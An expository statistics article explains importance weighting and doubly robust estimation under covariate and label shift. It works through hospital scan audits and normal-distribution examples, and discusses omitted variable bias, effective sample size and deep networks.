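# Importance weighting and doubly robust estimators under distribution shift, and the bias from omitted variables

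## What are covariate shift, label shift and omitted variables?

Distribution shift is a difference between the population that supplied a statistical model's training data and the population where the model is used. For example, a hospital may buy a scan-reading model trained on another hospital's patients. Two families of methods correct for this difference. Importance weighting counts some of the old cases more heavily than others, so that their weighted average represents the new population. Doubly robust estimators add a model that predicts the outcome, and they converge to the correct answer as the sample grows if either the weights or the predictions are right. Both families rely on measured variables. An unmeasured variable can bias both the weights and the predictions, and more data of the same kind does not remove that bias.

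The problem is common. Lenders typically train credit models on customers they approved and then apply those models to applicants they rejected (Lee and Ma, 2025, *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*). In drug discovery, chemists may pick compounds for screening by their molecular properties, so the screened compounds differ systematically from the wider range of chemicals (Lang, Zhang and Liu, 2026, *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift*).

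In the standard setting, an analyst has pairs of inputs X and an outcome Y from a source distribution P, but only inputs from a target distribution Q. The analyst wants to estimate the average of Y over the target, $E_Q[Y]$. The data alone cannot determine this average because they include no Y from Q. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call the task impossible without assumptions about how the joint distribution of X and Y changes. The analyst has to assume that something stays the same between P and Q, and the types of shift differ in what stays the same.

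### Covariate shift and label shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of X changes but the distribution of Y given X stays the same: $q(x) \neq p(x)$ but $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. In hiring, for example, Lang and colleagues observe that past selection may have favoured certain academic records, so earlier recruits may differ from current applicants. Covariate shift holds if an applicant with a given record would do as well in the job as an earlier recruit with the same record. A slightly weaker condition is enough for estimating an average. Lee and Ma require only that the mean of Y given X be the same under P and Q, so the spread of Y given X can change.

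Under label shift, the distribution of Y changes while the distribution of X given Y stays the same: $q(y) \neq p(y)$ but $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August on a year of chest X-rays, 0.1% of them from patients with pneumonia. For several months the detector flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. The detector hasn't changed, so the patients must have. This is label shift if more patients have pneumonia but diseased lungs look the same as they did in August.

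Assuming covariate shift here would be a serious mistake. Suppose the only input is whether the patient coughs, and that 80% of people with pneumonia cough, compared with 10% of everyone else. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, about 0.8% of those who cough have it. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, that figure rises to about 30%. The probability of pneumonia given a cough changes greatly, even though the rates of coughing among people with and without pneumonia stay the same.

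Which assumption suits a problem depends largely on what causes what. Lipton and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, associate covariate shift with predicting effects from causes and label shift with predicting causes from effects. For images, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) suggest in *Causality matters in medical imaging* asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. Editing a photo of a skin lesion would not change the biopsy result, because the disease produced both the result and the image, so label shift is the natural candidate. A dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" might well change, because the dermatologist formed it by looking at the image. Castro and colleagues warn that many cases are less clear. A radiologist's report, for example, may draw on blood tests as well as the scan.

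Different outcome rates in two groups do not by themselves establish label shift. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) studies patients with private insurance and patients on Medicaid or Medicare, the American public programmes, and takes the shorter survival of the publicly insured as a sign that label shift is possible. The difference could also come from covariate shift, because Medicare mainly serves people over 65, and the groups could differ in age but have the same survival at each age. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes a mixed case, in which the rate of a disease at each age changes but the distribution of symptoms given age and disease status does not.

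### Conditional shift and overlap

Conditional shift, which many papers call concept shift, means that the distribution of Y given the measured X differs between P and Q. Label shift usually causes it, as in the cough example, but in a form regular enough to correct. Other cases have no such regularity. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) mention models that predict from a household's attributes whether it receives food stamps. American states set different eligibility rules, so identical households in different states can have different outcomes, and reweighting households from one state will not reveal another state's rules. In medicine, Castro and colleagues describe annotation shift, where staff at two sites would label the same scan differently.

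The remaining condition is overlap, which means that every case possible under Q must also be possible under P. A lender that has never approved anyone without a bank account has no repayment records for such people, and reweighting the records it does have cannot fill the gap. According to *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), this condition is called absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference and support overlap in importance sampling. Without overlap, covariate shift is hard even to define. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) stresses that where P gives an input no probability, the distribution of Y given that input is undefined under P, so it cannot be compared with the distribution under Q.

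For label shift, the condition applies to outcomes. When Y is discrete, the source data must include examples of every class, but they may include very few of some classes. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 36 of 78 cases in a test set from Duke University were malignant, compared with 447 of 449 in a set from the company iCAD. Both sets contain both classes, but an analyst who reweighted the iCAD cases to match Duke's proportions would have to give each of the two benign cases a weight of about 121.

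### The weighting identity

Covariate shift and overlap together allow an analyst to compute a target average from source data. Write $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ for the density ratio, or importance weight, which is how much more likely an input is under Q than under P. Then

$$E_Q[Y] = \sum_x q(x)\,E_Q[Y \mid x] = \sum_x q(x)\,E_P[Y \mid x]$$

$$\phantom{E_Q[Y]} = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,E_P[Y \mid x] = E_P[\,w(X)\,Y\,].$$

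The derivation uses covariate shift once, at the end of the first line, where the source's average of Y given x replaces the target's. It uses overlap at the start of the second line, which multiplies and divides by $p(x)$ and so needs $p(x) > 0$ wherever $q(x) > 0$. The other steps are routine algebra, and for continuous inputs integrals replace the sums. Mathematicians call this reweighting a change of measure. Lang and colleagues trace its use against covariate shift to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The weights average exactly 1 under P, so they shift emphasis between cases without adding any overall. In practice, the analyst doesn't know w and has to estimate it from the two sets of inputs.

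Weighting also applies to label shift. In general, the weight is the ratio of joint densities, $q(x,y)/p(x,y)$. Under covariate shift, the conditional density of Y given X is the same in P and Q, so it cancels and leaves $q(x)/p(x)$. Under label shift, the conditional density of X given Y cancels instead, which leaves $q(y)/p(y)$. The analyst can't estimate this last ratio by counting outcomes, because none are observed from Q.

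*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) uses a model's loss as Y instead of a label. The loss is a number that measures how bad the model's answer is on one case. The identity can then be used to evaluate the model on the target, because it gives the average loss there from labelled source cases. It can also be used for training. Lee and Ma write the target's squared error as a weighted squared error over the source, so a model that minimises the weighted error also minimises the target's error.

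When a loss replaces Y, the assumption is that cases with the same X have the same average loss under P and Q. If X is the model's complete input, ordinary covariate shift guarantees this, because the loss depends only on the input and the label. If X is a coarse summary of the input, such as the type of scanner, the analyst is also assuming that scans from the same type of scanner do not differ between P and Q in whatever makes them hard to read.

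### Missing data and causal inference

Statisticians knew this structure before machine learning researchers named it covariate shift. If the source and target data are stacked in one table, the target rows are the rows with Y missing. Survey statisticians say that data are missing at random when the chance that a value is missing depends only on what the table records, and in that case Y given X has the same distribution in the complete and incomplete rows. Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026), in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, work this out for tables with missing values in several columns, where filling in each column is a separate covariate shift problem. The rows where that column's entry is present are the source, and the rows where it is missing are the target.

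Causal inference fits the pattern because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, treat it as a missing data problem in which at least half of the possible outcomes are missing. Suppose we want to know how treated patients would have fared untreated. The untreated patients are the source, the treated patients are the target, and Y is the outcome without treatment. Subtracting the estimated average of Y in the target from the treated patients' actual average outcome estimates the average effect of treatment on the treated. Lyu and Liu, in *Improve Efficiency of Doubly Robust Estimator when Propensity Score is Misspecified*, state the equivalence directly and liken covariate shift to the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, which says that no unrecorded variable influences both who gets the treatment and how they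 fare.

| Field | Y is available for | Y is wanted for | Name for the assumption about Y given X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | labelled source cases | unlabelled target cases | covariate shift |
| Missing data | complete rows | rows without Y | missing at random |
| Causal inference (effect on the treated) | untreated patients | treated patients | ignorability, or no unmeasured confounding |

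Methods carry over along with the assumptions. Ding and Li name weighting and imputation (filling in the missing values from a model) as the two approaches that underpin both older fields. The design of a randomised experiment guarantees ignorability, but Ding and Li write that in observational data the assumption cannot be validated directly from the data. The same is true of the covariate shift assumption when there are no outcomes from Q.

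### A scan reader at two hospitals

In this invented example of the method, a model reads chest scans. Auditors test it at hospital P, where they know the correct diagnoses, and hospital Q then starts using it. Y is 1 if the model errs on a scan and 0 otherwise, so the average of Y is the error rate. X records whether the scan came from a portable machine, which staff bring to patients who cannot easily get to the radiology department.

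| | Share of scans at P | Share of scans at Q | Error rate in the audit at P | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scanner | 50% | 20% | 14% | 0.4 |
| Portable scanner | 50% | 80% | 36% | 1.6 |

The plain error rate at P is 0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 36% = 25%. Portable machines take 80% of the scans at Hospital Q but only 50% at P, so each portable scan in the audit should count 80/50 = 1.6 times and each standard scan 20/50 = 0.4 times. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.4 × 14% + 0.5 × 1.6 × 36% = 31.6%. If the model errs equally often on each type of scan at both hospitals, Q should expect an error rate of 31.6%, and the audit's unweighted figure is 6.6 percentage points too low for Q.

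Real hospitals differ at least this much. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) compared chest X-rays from three American institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital, about 80% of the scans with a recorded machine type were portable (31,838 of 39,574). The records showed pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Models usually did worse on scans from institutions outside their training data. The model trained on Mount Sinai scans scored 0.802 on new scans from that hospital and 0.717 on NIH scans, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every scan with pneumonia ranks above every scan without it. Neither single-hospital model did significantly worse on scans from the third site, Indiana University, than on new scans from its own institution, but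 Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop.

These differences involve more than one type of shift. Mount Sinai's patients were 16 years older on average than the NIH's, which changes the inputs, and the rate of disease differed nearly thirtyfold. The labels were also produced differently. One text-processing program labeled the NIH's reports, another labeled Mount Sinai's, and human curators labeled Indiana's. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy could therefore come from conditional shift, in which similar scans get different labels.

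The invented audit has a simpler gap. Hospital P recorded the scanner type but not how ill each patient was. Such gaps are common. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* argues that clinics may not routinely assess image quality or patients' other illnesses when they validate a model, and do so even less once it is in use.

Severity may be an omitted variable, U, here. An omitted variable is one that is missing from the data, or from the model's internal representation of the data, and that differs between P and Q and affects Y. The auditors could ignore severity if it made no difference to the model's errors, or if Q's patients were sicker only because more of them needed a portable scan, in which case the weights on scanner type would already correct for it. But if severity affects the errors and differs between P and Q among patients scanned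 on the same type of machine, covariate shift can hold given scanner type and severity together and fail given scanner type alone.

*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) provides terms for comparing the two situations. The long version of an analysis uses X and U, and the short version, which gave the 31.6% estimate, uses X alone. Omitted variable bias is the difference between the long and short estimates when both have unlimited data.

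## How does importance weighting correct for covariate shift, and when does it help?

When covariate shift holds given the measured X, importance weighting allows an analyst to train a model for the target with outcomes from the source alone. Shimodaira proposed this in 2000 for maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. Ordinary training picks the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n source cases. Shimodaira first multiplied each case's loss by its density ratio:

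$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

By the weighting identity, the expected value of this weighted loss for any fixed θ is the model's average loss on the target.

For example, suppose X is normal with variance 1 in both populations, with mean 0 in the source and mean 1 in the target, and the average of Y given x is x² in both. An analyst with plenty of source data fits a straight line by least squares. Without weights, the best line is flat, y = 1, because the falling left half of the curve cancels the rising right half. But 84% of target cases lie on the right half, where the curve rises, and with weights the best line is y = 2x. Over the target, the average squared gap between line and curve is 7 for the unweighted line and 2 for the weighted one. Neither line fits the whole curve, but the weighted line's largest errors are where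 the target has few cases.

### Estimating the density ratio

Most current methods estimate the ratio w directly, because estimating the densities p and q separately and dividing one by the other magnifies the errors in both estimates, as Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024) warn in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*. For example, where p is truly 0.002, an estimate of 0.001 doubles the weight.

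One method uses an ordinary classifier. The analyst stacks the n source inputs and m target inputs in one table, labels each row with its origin, and trains a classifier to predict the origin from x. Near a given x, the table should contain source and target rows in the proportion $n\,p(x)$ to $m\,q(x)$. The odds that a row comes from the target are therefore $m\,q(x)/n\,p(x)$, and rescaling them by the sample sizes gives the weight:

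$$w(x) = \frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{\Pr(\text{target}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{source}\mid x)}$$

Suppose the auditors have 1,000 scans from hospital P, 500 of them portable, and 2,000 from hospital Q, 1,600 of them portable. The odds that a portable scan comes from Q are 1,600 to 500, or 3.2. Multiplying by 1,000/2,000 gives 1.6, the weight in the audit. This requires the classifier to produce accurate probabilities, not just classify most of the scans correctly. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, add that the theory behind classifier methods typically makes the strong assumption that the true ratio follows a particular formula. The two normal distributions above satisfy a common version of this assumption because the logarithm of their ratio is $x - 1/2$, a straight line, which is the form logistic regression fits.

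Another method fits a function s(x) to the ratio by least squares. This looks impossible at first, since nobody has observed values of w to fit. Expanding the square removes the difficulty:

$$\tfrac12 E_P[(s-w)^2] = \tfrac12 E_P[s^2] - E_P[s\,w] + \tfrac12 E_P[w^2]$$

The last term does not depend on s, so the analyst can drop it. The middle term is a weighted source average, which equals the plain target average $E_Q[s]$. Both remaining terms are averages that the analyst can compute from inputs alone. Kato and colleagues use a version called unconstrained least-squares importance fitting, or uLSIF, which minimises

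$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s(\tilde x_j) \;+\; R(s),$$

where the $\tilde x_j$ are target inputs and R is a penalty on complicated functions. The practical attraction of uLSIF is speed, because solving a set of linear equations gives the answer. In the hospital example s has only two values, a for standard scanners and b for portable ones. Without the penalty, the objective is $a^2/4 + b^2/4 - 0.2a - 0.8b$, and its minimum is at a = 0.4 and b = 1.6, the weights from the audit.

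Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the source resemble the target. For example, it could require the weighted average age in the source to equal the average age in the target. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, point out that matching a finite list of such averages need not yield the true density ratio, even with unlimited data. The method can match infinitely many averages at once by using a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs.

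Lang and colleagues choose the weights directly, without modelling the ratio. Their weights minimise the Wasserstein distance between the weighted source inputs and the target inputs, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. Each target case adds n/m to the weight of its nearest source case, so a source case that is not the nearest to any target case gets a weight of zero. They prove that the resulting estimate of a target average converges as fast as an ordinary average. Their proof for the basic version requires the average squared distance to the nearest neighbour to shrink faster than 1/n, which is hard to achieve with more than one continuous input. They also offer an enhanced version.

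Estimating w introduces its own error. Kato and colleagues cite an error for kernel-based ratio estimates that shrinks like $n^{-1/(2(1+\gamma))}$, where n is the smaller of the two sample sizes and γ lies between 0 and 1 depending on the ratio's form. Near γ = 1, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for an ordinary average. This error carries over to the model trained with the weights, and Kato and colleagues add an outcome model to reduce it.

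### Effective sample size

Even perfectly known weights make an estimate noisier, because the answer then depends mostly on the cases with large weights. If the outcomes all have the same variance σ², the variance of the weighted average is about $\sigma^2 E_P[w^2]/n$, compared with $\sigma^2/n$ for an unweighted average. The weighted data are therefore worth about as much as a smaller unweighted sample from the target:

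$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{E_P[w^2]}$$

In the hospital audit, the average squared weight is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 1.6² = 1.36, so 1,000 weighted scans give about as much precision as 735 unweighted ones. For an error rate near 31.6%, this raises the standard error from about 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points. Weighting is still worthwhile here because it removes a bias of 6.6 points.

The bargain worsens quickly as the populations move apart. Take two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by d. The weight is $w(x) = \exp(dx - d^2/2)$, and its average square is

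$$E_P[w^2] = E_P\!\left[e^{2dX - d^2}\right] = e^{2d^2 - d^2} = e^{d^2}.$$

At d = 1 this is 2.7, so 1,000 source cases count as 368 target cases. At d = 2 it is 55. At d = 3 it is about 8,100, so 10,000 source cases count as little more than one target case. Half of the target cases then lie above x = 3, where a source sample of 10,000 has about 13 cases.

An effective sample size computed from the observed weights can hide this problem. At d = 3, the average of w² comes mostly from inputs near x = 6, but only about one source case in a billion is above 6. A realistic sample contains no cases that extreme, so its average squared weight will usually be far too low and its effective sample size far too high.

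Small shifts in many inputs add up to a large one. If the inputs are independent, their values of d² add, so nine inputs that each shift by one standard deviation raise the average squared weight as much as one input that shifts by three. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, note that a shift in an input unrelated to Y changes the weights and can raise the variance without changing what the model should predict. If only one of the nine inputs affects Y, weighting on that input alone gives an average squared weight of 2.7 instead of 8,100, and the estimate is still correct.

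Jiao and colleagues build a training method on this observation. They train a network to compress the inputs into a short list of features that retains the information about Y. They then estimate the density ratio of those features with a domain classifier and train a weighted predictor on them. Under their assumptions, the bound on the excess error shrinks like $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+k)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where k is the number of dimensions in which the data are weighted and β measures how smooth the functions are. With β = 2, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as much data when k = 20 and 8 times as much when k = 2. Across six synthetic and real datasets, using both learned features and weights gave higher average accuracy than using either alone or neither.

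The saving depends on the features keeping all the information in X that matters for Y. If they lose some of it, the distribution of Y given the features can differ between source and target even when the distribution of Y given X is the same, so Jiao and colleagues' general error bound includes extra terms for this loss. An input that affects Y and shifts between the populations becomes an omitted variable if it is dropped.

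### Clipping and flattening the weights

Analysts often limit the damage from large weights by clipping them, which means replacing every weight above a ceiling D with D. The estimate becomes steadier but acquires a bias, because the cases with the largest weights are those that represent the parts of the target that the source covers worst. The bias in a target average is

$$E_P[\min(w,D)\,Y] - E_P[w\,Y] = -E_P[\max(w-D,\,0)\,Y].$$

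For the normal distributions with d = 3, clipping the weights at 20 removes 57% of the total weight. After the analyst rescales the remaining weights to average 1, their average square is about 23, compared with 8,100 without clipping. But the average input in the weighted data is now 2.1, while in the target it is 3, so the analyst has a fairly precise estimate for a population somewhere between the source and the target.

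A gentler alternative is to raise every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, which Kimura and Hino also credit to Shimodaira's original paper. At λ = 0 every case counts equally, and at λ = 1 the weights are the full density ratio. For normal distributions, the weighted source behaves like a normal population whose mean has moved a fraction λ of the way to the target mean. The following table applies this to the straight line and the curve x², with d = 1.

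| Exponent λ | Fitted line | Squared gap on the target | Effective size of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | y = 1 | 7.00 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | y = x + 0.75 | 3.06 | 779 |
| 1 | y = 2x | 2.00 | 368 |

Half of the correction removes about four-fifths of the avoidable error and reduces the effective sample size by less than a quarter. With unlimited data λ = 1 is best, but in a small or noisy sample an intermediate value may do better. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, explain that the best exponent depends on unknowns such as the noise level and how badly the model's form fits the truth. They fit the model at several exponents and average the fits, using a data-based criterion to choose the averaging weights.

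Relative weights, a third option, replace $q/p$ with $q/((1-\alpha)p + \alpha q)$ for some α between 0 and 1. They never exceed 1/α, so with α = 0.1 no case can have a weight above 10. Like clipped and flattened weights, they make the estimate more stable but introduce bias.

Liu and colleagues use relative weights to estimate the ordinary ratio w. Much of the earlier theory assumed that w is bounded or that the analyst already knows it. Normal distributions with different means violate the first assumption, since their ratio grows without limit. Liu and colleagues first estimate the relative ratio φ, which is bounded and therefore easier to learn. They then clip it slightly below its maximum and convert it back with the formula $w = (1-\alpha)\varphi/(1-\alpha\varphi)$. As the sample grows, the upper limit on the final weights rises and the clipping bias approaches zero. Their proof requires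 that φ is smooth and that the average of some power of w higher than the second is finite.

The proof also shows that the number of unlabelled inputs must grow faster than the number of labelled cases to guarantee a nearly optimal regression across the full range of smoothness that Liu and colleagues consider. For the roughest ratios the theory covers, it must grow as the square of the number of labelled cases, so ten times as many labelled cases require a hundred times as many unlabelled inputs. Liu and colleagues consider this reasonable where unlabelled data are cheap to collect, as with text from the web, but acknowledge that all three steps introduce some bias, which may slow convergence. A 2026 method by Zheng and colleagues makes a different trade-off. According to Liu and colleagues, it estimates the logarithm of the ratio, and its theory requires the true ratio to stay above some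 positive minimum.

Weighting can keep much of the effective sample size even when the ratio is unbounded. Liu and colleagues give the example of a source spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a target with density −log x, where the weight grows without limit as x approaches 0. The average squared weight is only 2, so weighting halves the effective sample size. For the normal distributions at d = 3, every power of w also has a finite average, but weighting removes nearly all of the effective sample size. A proof that an estimator converges as the sample grows therefore gives little indication of whether 10,000 cases are enough.

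### When the model is already correct

Weighting helped the straight line because the line could not follow the curve and had to be wrong somewhere. If the analyst had fitted a quadratic, the weighted and unweighted fits would both have converged to x². In general, if some setting of a model's parameters describes Y given X correctly everywhere, that setting minimises the average loss under both P and Q. Statisticians call a model well specified if it has such a setting and misspecified if it doesn't.

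For well-specified models, weighting is worse than unnecessary. Shimodaira showed that unweighted maximum likelihood has the lowest variance among weighted likelihood methods in large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this to finite samples and to every possible method. They prove that the excess loss of unweighted maximum likelihood on the target is, up to constant and logarithmic factors, at most

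$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\mathcal I_Q\,\mathcal I_P^{-1})}{n},$$

and that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Here $\mathcal I_P$ and $\mathcal I_Q$ are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much a case from each population reveals about the parameters. The inverse $\mathcal I_P^{-1}$ describes how uncertain the parameters are after training on the source, and $\mathcal I_Q$ describes how much that uncertainty costs on the target. The result does not require the density ratio to have an upper limit.

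Linear regression through the origin with one input shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the input is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 in the source and d in the target. For unweighted training, the trace in Ge and colleagues' formula is 1 + d², which is 2 at d = 1 and 10 at d = 3. The corresponding quantity for weighted training, from Shimodaira's large-sample theory, is 6.8 at d = 1 and about 30,000 at d = 3. Weighting does worse because it effectively discards most of the source data, all of which help to estimate the line when the same line is correct everywhere.

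When the model is misspecified, weighted training can instead outperform unweighted training. Ge and colleagues give cases in which the unweighted fit converges to the wrong answer and the weighted fit converges to the best available one. They also construct a setting in which no method beats weighting by more than a constant factor. Unlike their guarantee for unweighted training, their guarantee for weighted training requires an upper bound on the density ratio.

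Researchers disagree about whether modern models are well specified or misspecified in practice. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. But their theorem covers models with a fixed number of parameters, so flexibility does not settle the question. They also cite a 2023 proof by Ma and colleagues that unweighted training can be suboptimal for kernel methods, which are more flexible. Kimura and Hino cite another 2023 paper, in which Gogolashvili and colleagues found weighting necessary for kernel methods when they are misspecified.

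A large shift increases the variance of weighted estimates, and it also makes it hard to confirm that the model is correct enough to do without weights. At d = 3, a source sample of 1,000 has one or two cases above x = 3, where half the target lies. If the true relationship bends there, the analyst will probably not notice.

The averaging method of Zhang and colleagues does not require the analyst to know in advance whether the model is well specified. For misspecified linear models, they prove that the method's error approaches that of the best mixture of their candidate fits. For well-specified ones, a penalty moves the average towards the unweighted fit as the sample grows. In simulations and on real data, the method often predicted better than rules that select a single exponent. The theory covers linear models with a fixed set of terms, so it does not extend directly to neural networks.

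### Deep networks

Neural networks for classification are often large enough to label every training case correctly. Weights influence how a model trades errors on some training cases against errors on others, and in principle a network that large doesn't have to make that trade. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights still matter. In the main experiment, they trained convolutional networks on 5,000 photos of cats and 5,000 of dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They used 17 class weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained each network for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

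Early in training, the importance weights had a large effect on the share of test images that a network classified as dogs. By the end, there was no clear relation between the weights and that share, even though the weights differed by a factor of tens of thousands. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same importance weights but different random starting points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine random starts for each weighting before computing the first.

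The same thing happened with BERT, a language model, when it was trained to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. But the models with extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, and practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. At ordinary training lengths, the weights would still have had an effect, though its size would have depended on when training stopped.

Cats and dogs are easy to tell apart, so the networks may have been close to a correct model and not needed weights. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. An image that looks like a dog then has the label "dog" with odds of 19 to 1, so a weight above 19 on the cat class should lead an ideal classifier to call every image a cat. The weights again made little difference, because the networks had memorised the flipped labels. Weights can thus have little effect on a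 network even when they should change its predictions, whereas the well-specified models of Ge and colleagues don't need weights.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect of weighting. So did batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals during training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing training images of one class made networks predict that class less often, and giving the remaining images more weight did not compensate.

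Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading mathematically. Call the strength of a model's score in favour of the correct label the margin, M. For the usual classification losses, the loss on a confidently correct case is about $e^{-M}$, and a weight w changes it to

$$w\,e^{-M} = e^{-(M-\log w)}.$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by log 256, or about 5.5. Once a model classifies every training case correctly, further training keeps reducing the loss by scaling up the parameters, so the margins grow without limit and a fixed reduction of 5.5 becomes negligible. For linear models, Xu and colleagues prove that every weighting leads to the same boundary, the one with the widest gap between the classes. The bound on the remaining distance to that boundary shrinks only with the logarithm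 of the number of training steps, which is consistent with how slowly the effect of the weights fades in the experiments. If no boundary separates the classes, the weights permanently affect the solution.

Xu and colleagues also bound a network's error on the target after finite training by a sum that includes a term proportional to $\sqrt{(\chi^2+1)/n}$, where χ² measures the distance between the two populations. Since χ² + 1 equals the average squared weight, this term is one over the square root of the effective sample size. Distance between the populations therefore reduces the effective sample size for deep networks, as it does for a simple weighted average.

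Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, agree with this account of why the weights' effect fades, but attribute it to the loss function rather than the size of the network. They propose losses that fall more slowly, such as $1/M$ for a large margin $M$. The weighted loss is then $w/M = 1/(M/w)$, so a weight of 256 acts like dividing the margin by 256, and this effect stays significant as margins grow. In a theoretical setting with linear classifiers and classes of very unequal size, they prove that the widest-gap boundary has an error rate of at least 1/8 on a balanced target, and that the error of their weighted method falls to zero as the problem grows.

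Wang and colleagues also tested the idea on neural networks trained until they made no errors on the training data. One task used CIFAR-10 images, with ten times as many cats as dogs in training and equal numbers in testing. The other was to recognise hair colour in photos of celebrities, where the four combinations of hair colour and sex had between 33 and 1,446 training images and equal shares of the test set. With weights, networks trained with the new loss were up to 9% more accurate than those trained with the standard loss. Stopping training early improved accuracy with both losses, and the new loss's advantage remained statistically significant on the CIFAR-10 task.

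The weights that worked best were more extreme than density ratios. In the theoretical setting, if one class is τ times as common as the other in training, density-ratio weighting would weight the rare class by τ, but Wang and colleagues' guarantee uses a weight close to τ³. In the experiments, they raised the weights to the power 1.5 on one task and 2 on the other. With these weights, the training loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of the target loss, so the analyst has to tune them like any other setting. One competing method, after extensive tuning, was about 2% more accurate on the CIFAR-10 task.

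### Weights for testing a model

The effect of the weights fades only in training. A finished model's error rate on the target is an average, so an auditor estimating it still needs the weights, however the model was trained. This is true even if the model is well specified, because the best possible model can still make more errors on some inputs than on others, and the target may have more of the inputs it gets wrong more often.

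Importance weighting can also help in choosing between models. Analysts often compare models using cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Cross-validation on source data favours the model that does best on the source. Kimura and Hino describe a weighted version that multiplies each test loss by w and gives a nearly unbiased estimate of the error on the target.

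Nearly unbiased estimates can still be too low most of the time. Kimura and Hino cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which weighted estimates consistently understated the target error. Rare large weights are one possible cause. At d = 3, the largest input in a source sample of 1,000 will usually be a little above 3, so the sample covers almost none of the upper half of the target distribution. If the model does badly there, most samples will give an error estimate that is too low, and an occasional sample with one or two extreme inputs will give one that is much too high.

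## What does a doubly robust estimator protect against?

An analyst can also estimate a target average without weighting, by fitting an outcome model g to the labelled source cases, predicting Y for every target input and averaging the predictions. This estimate can go wrong if the outcome model is wrong, just as weighting can if the density ratio is wrong. A doubly robust estimator uses both the outcome model and the density ratio, and needs only one of them to be right.

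### Predicting and then correcting

The estimator adds a correction to the average prediction:

$$\hat\mu_{DR} = E_Q[g(X)] + E_P[\,w(X)\,(Y - g(X))\,]$$

In practice, sample averages replace the expectations. The first term is the average prediction over the target inputs. The difference Y − g(X) is the residual, or prediction error. The analyst can compute residuals only for source cases, but weighting them by w estimates the average residual in the target. Adding that estimate to the first term removes the bias in the predictions.

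Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, trace this construction to Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, who proposed it for sample surveys in 1976. Survey designers choose each person's chance of selection, so they know the weights, and the correction works no matter how poor the prediction model is. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao independently proposed a more general version in 1994, for estimating regression coefficients from incomplete data. Since nobody designs the process that makes data go missing, the analyst usually has to estimate the weights too, so it matters that a correct outcome model can make up for wrong weights.

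To see why one correct model is enough, write $w_0$ and $g_0$ for the true density ratio and the true average of Y given X. Under covariate shift the right answer is $E_Q[g_0]$. In the correction, Y averages $g_0$ at each input, so the estimator's error in the limit is

$$E_Q[g - g_0] + E_P[w\,(g_0 - g)].$$

The weighting identity turns the first term into $E_P[w_0(g - g_0)]$, and the two terms combine:

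$$\text{error} = E_P[\,(w_0 - w)(g - g_0)\,].$$

The error is the product of the weights' error and the outcome model's error, averaged over the source distribution. It is zero if either the weights or the outcome model is correct at every input.

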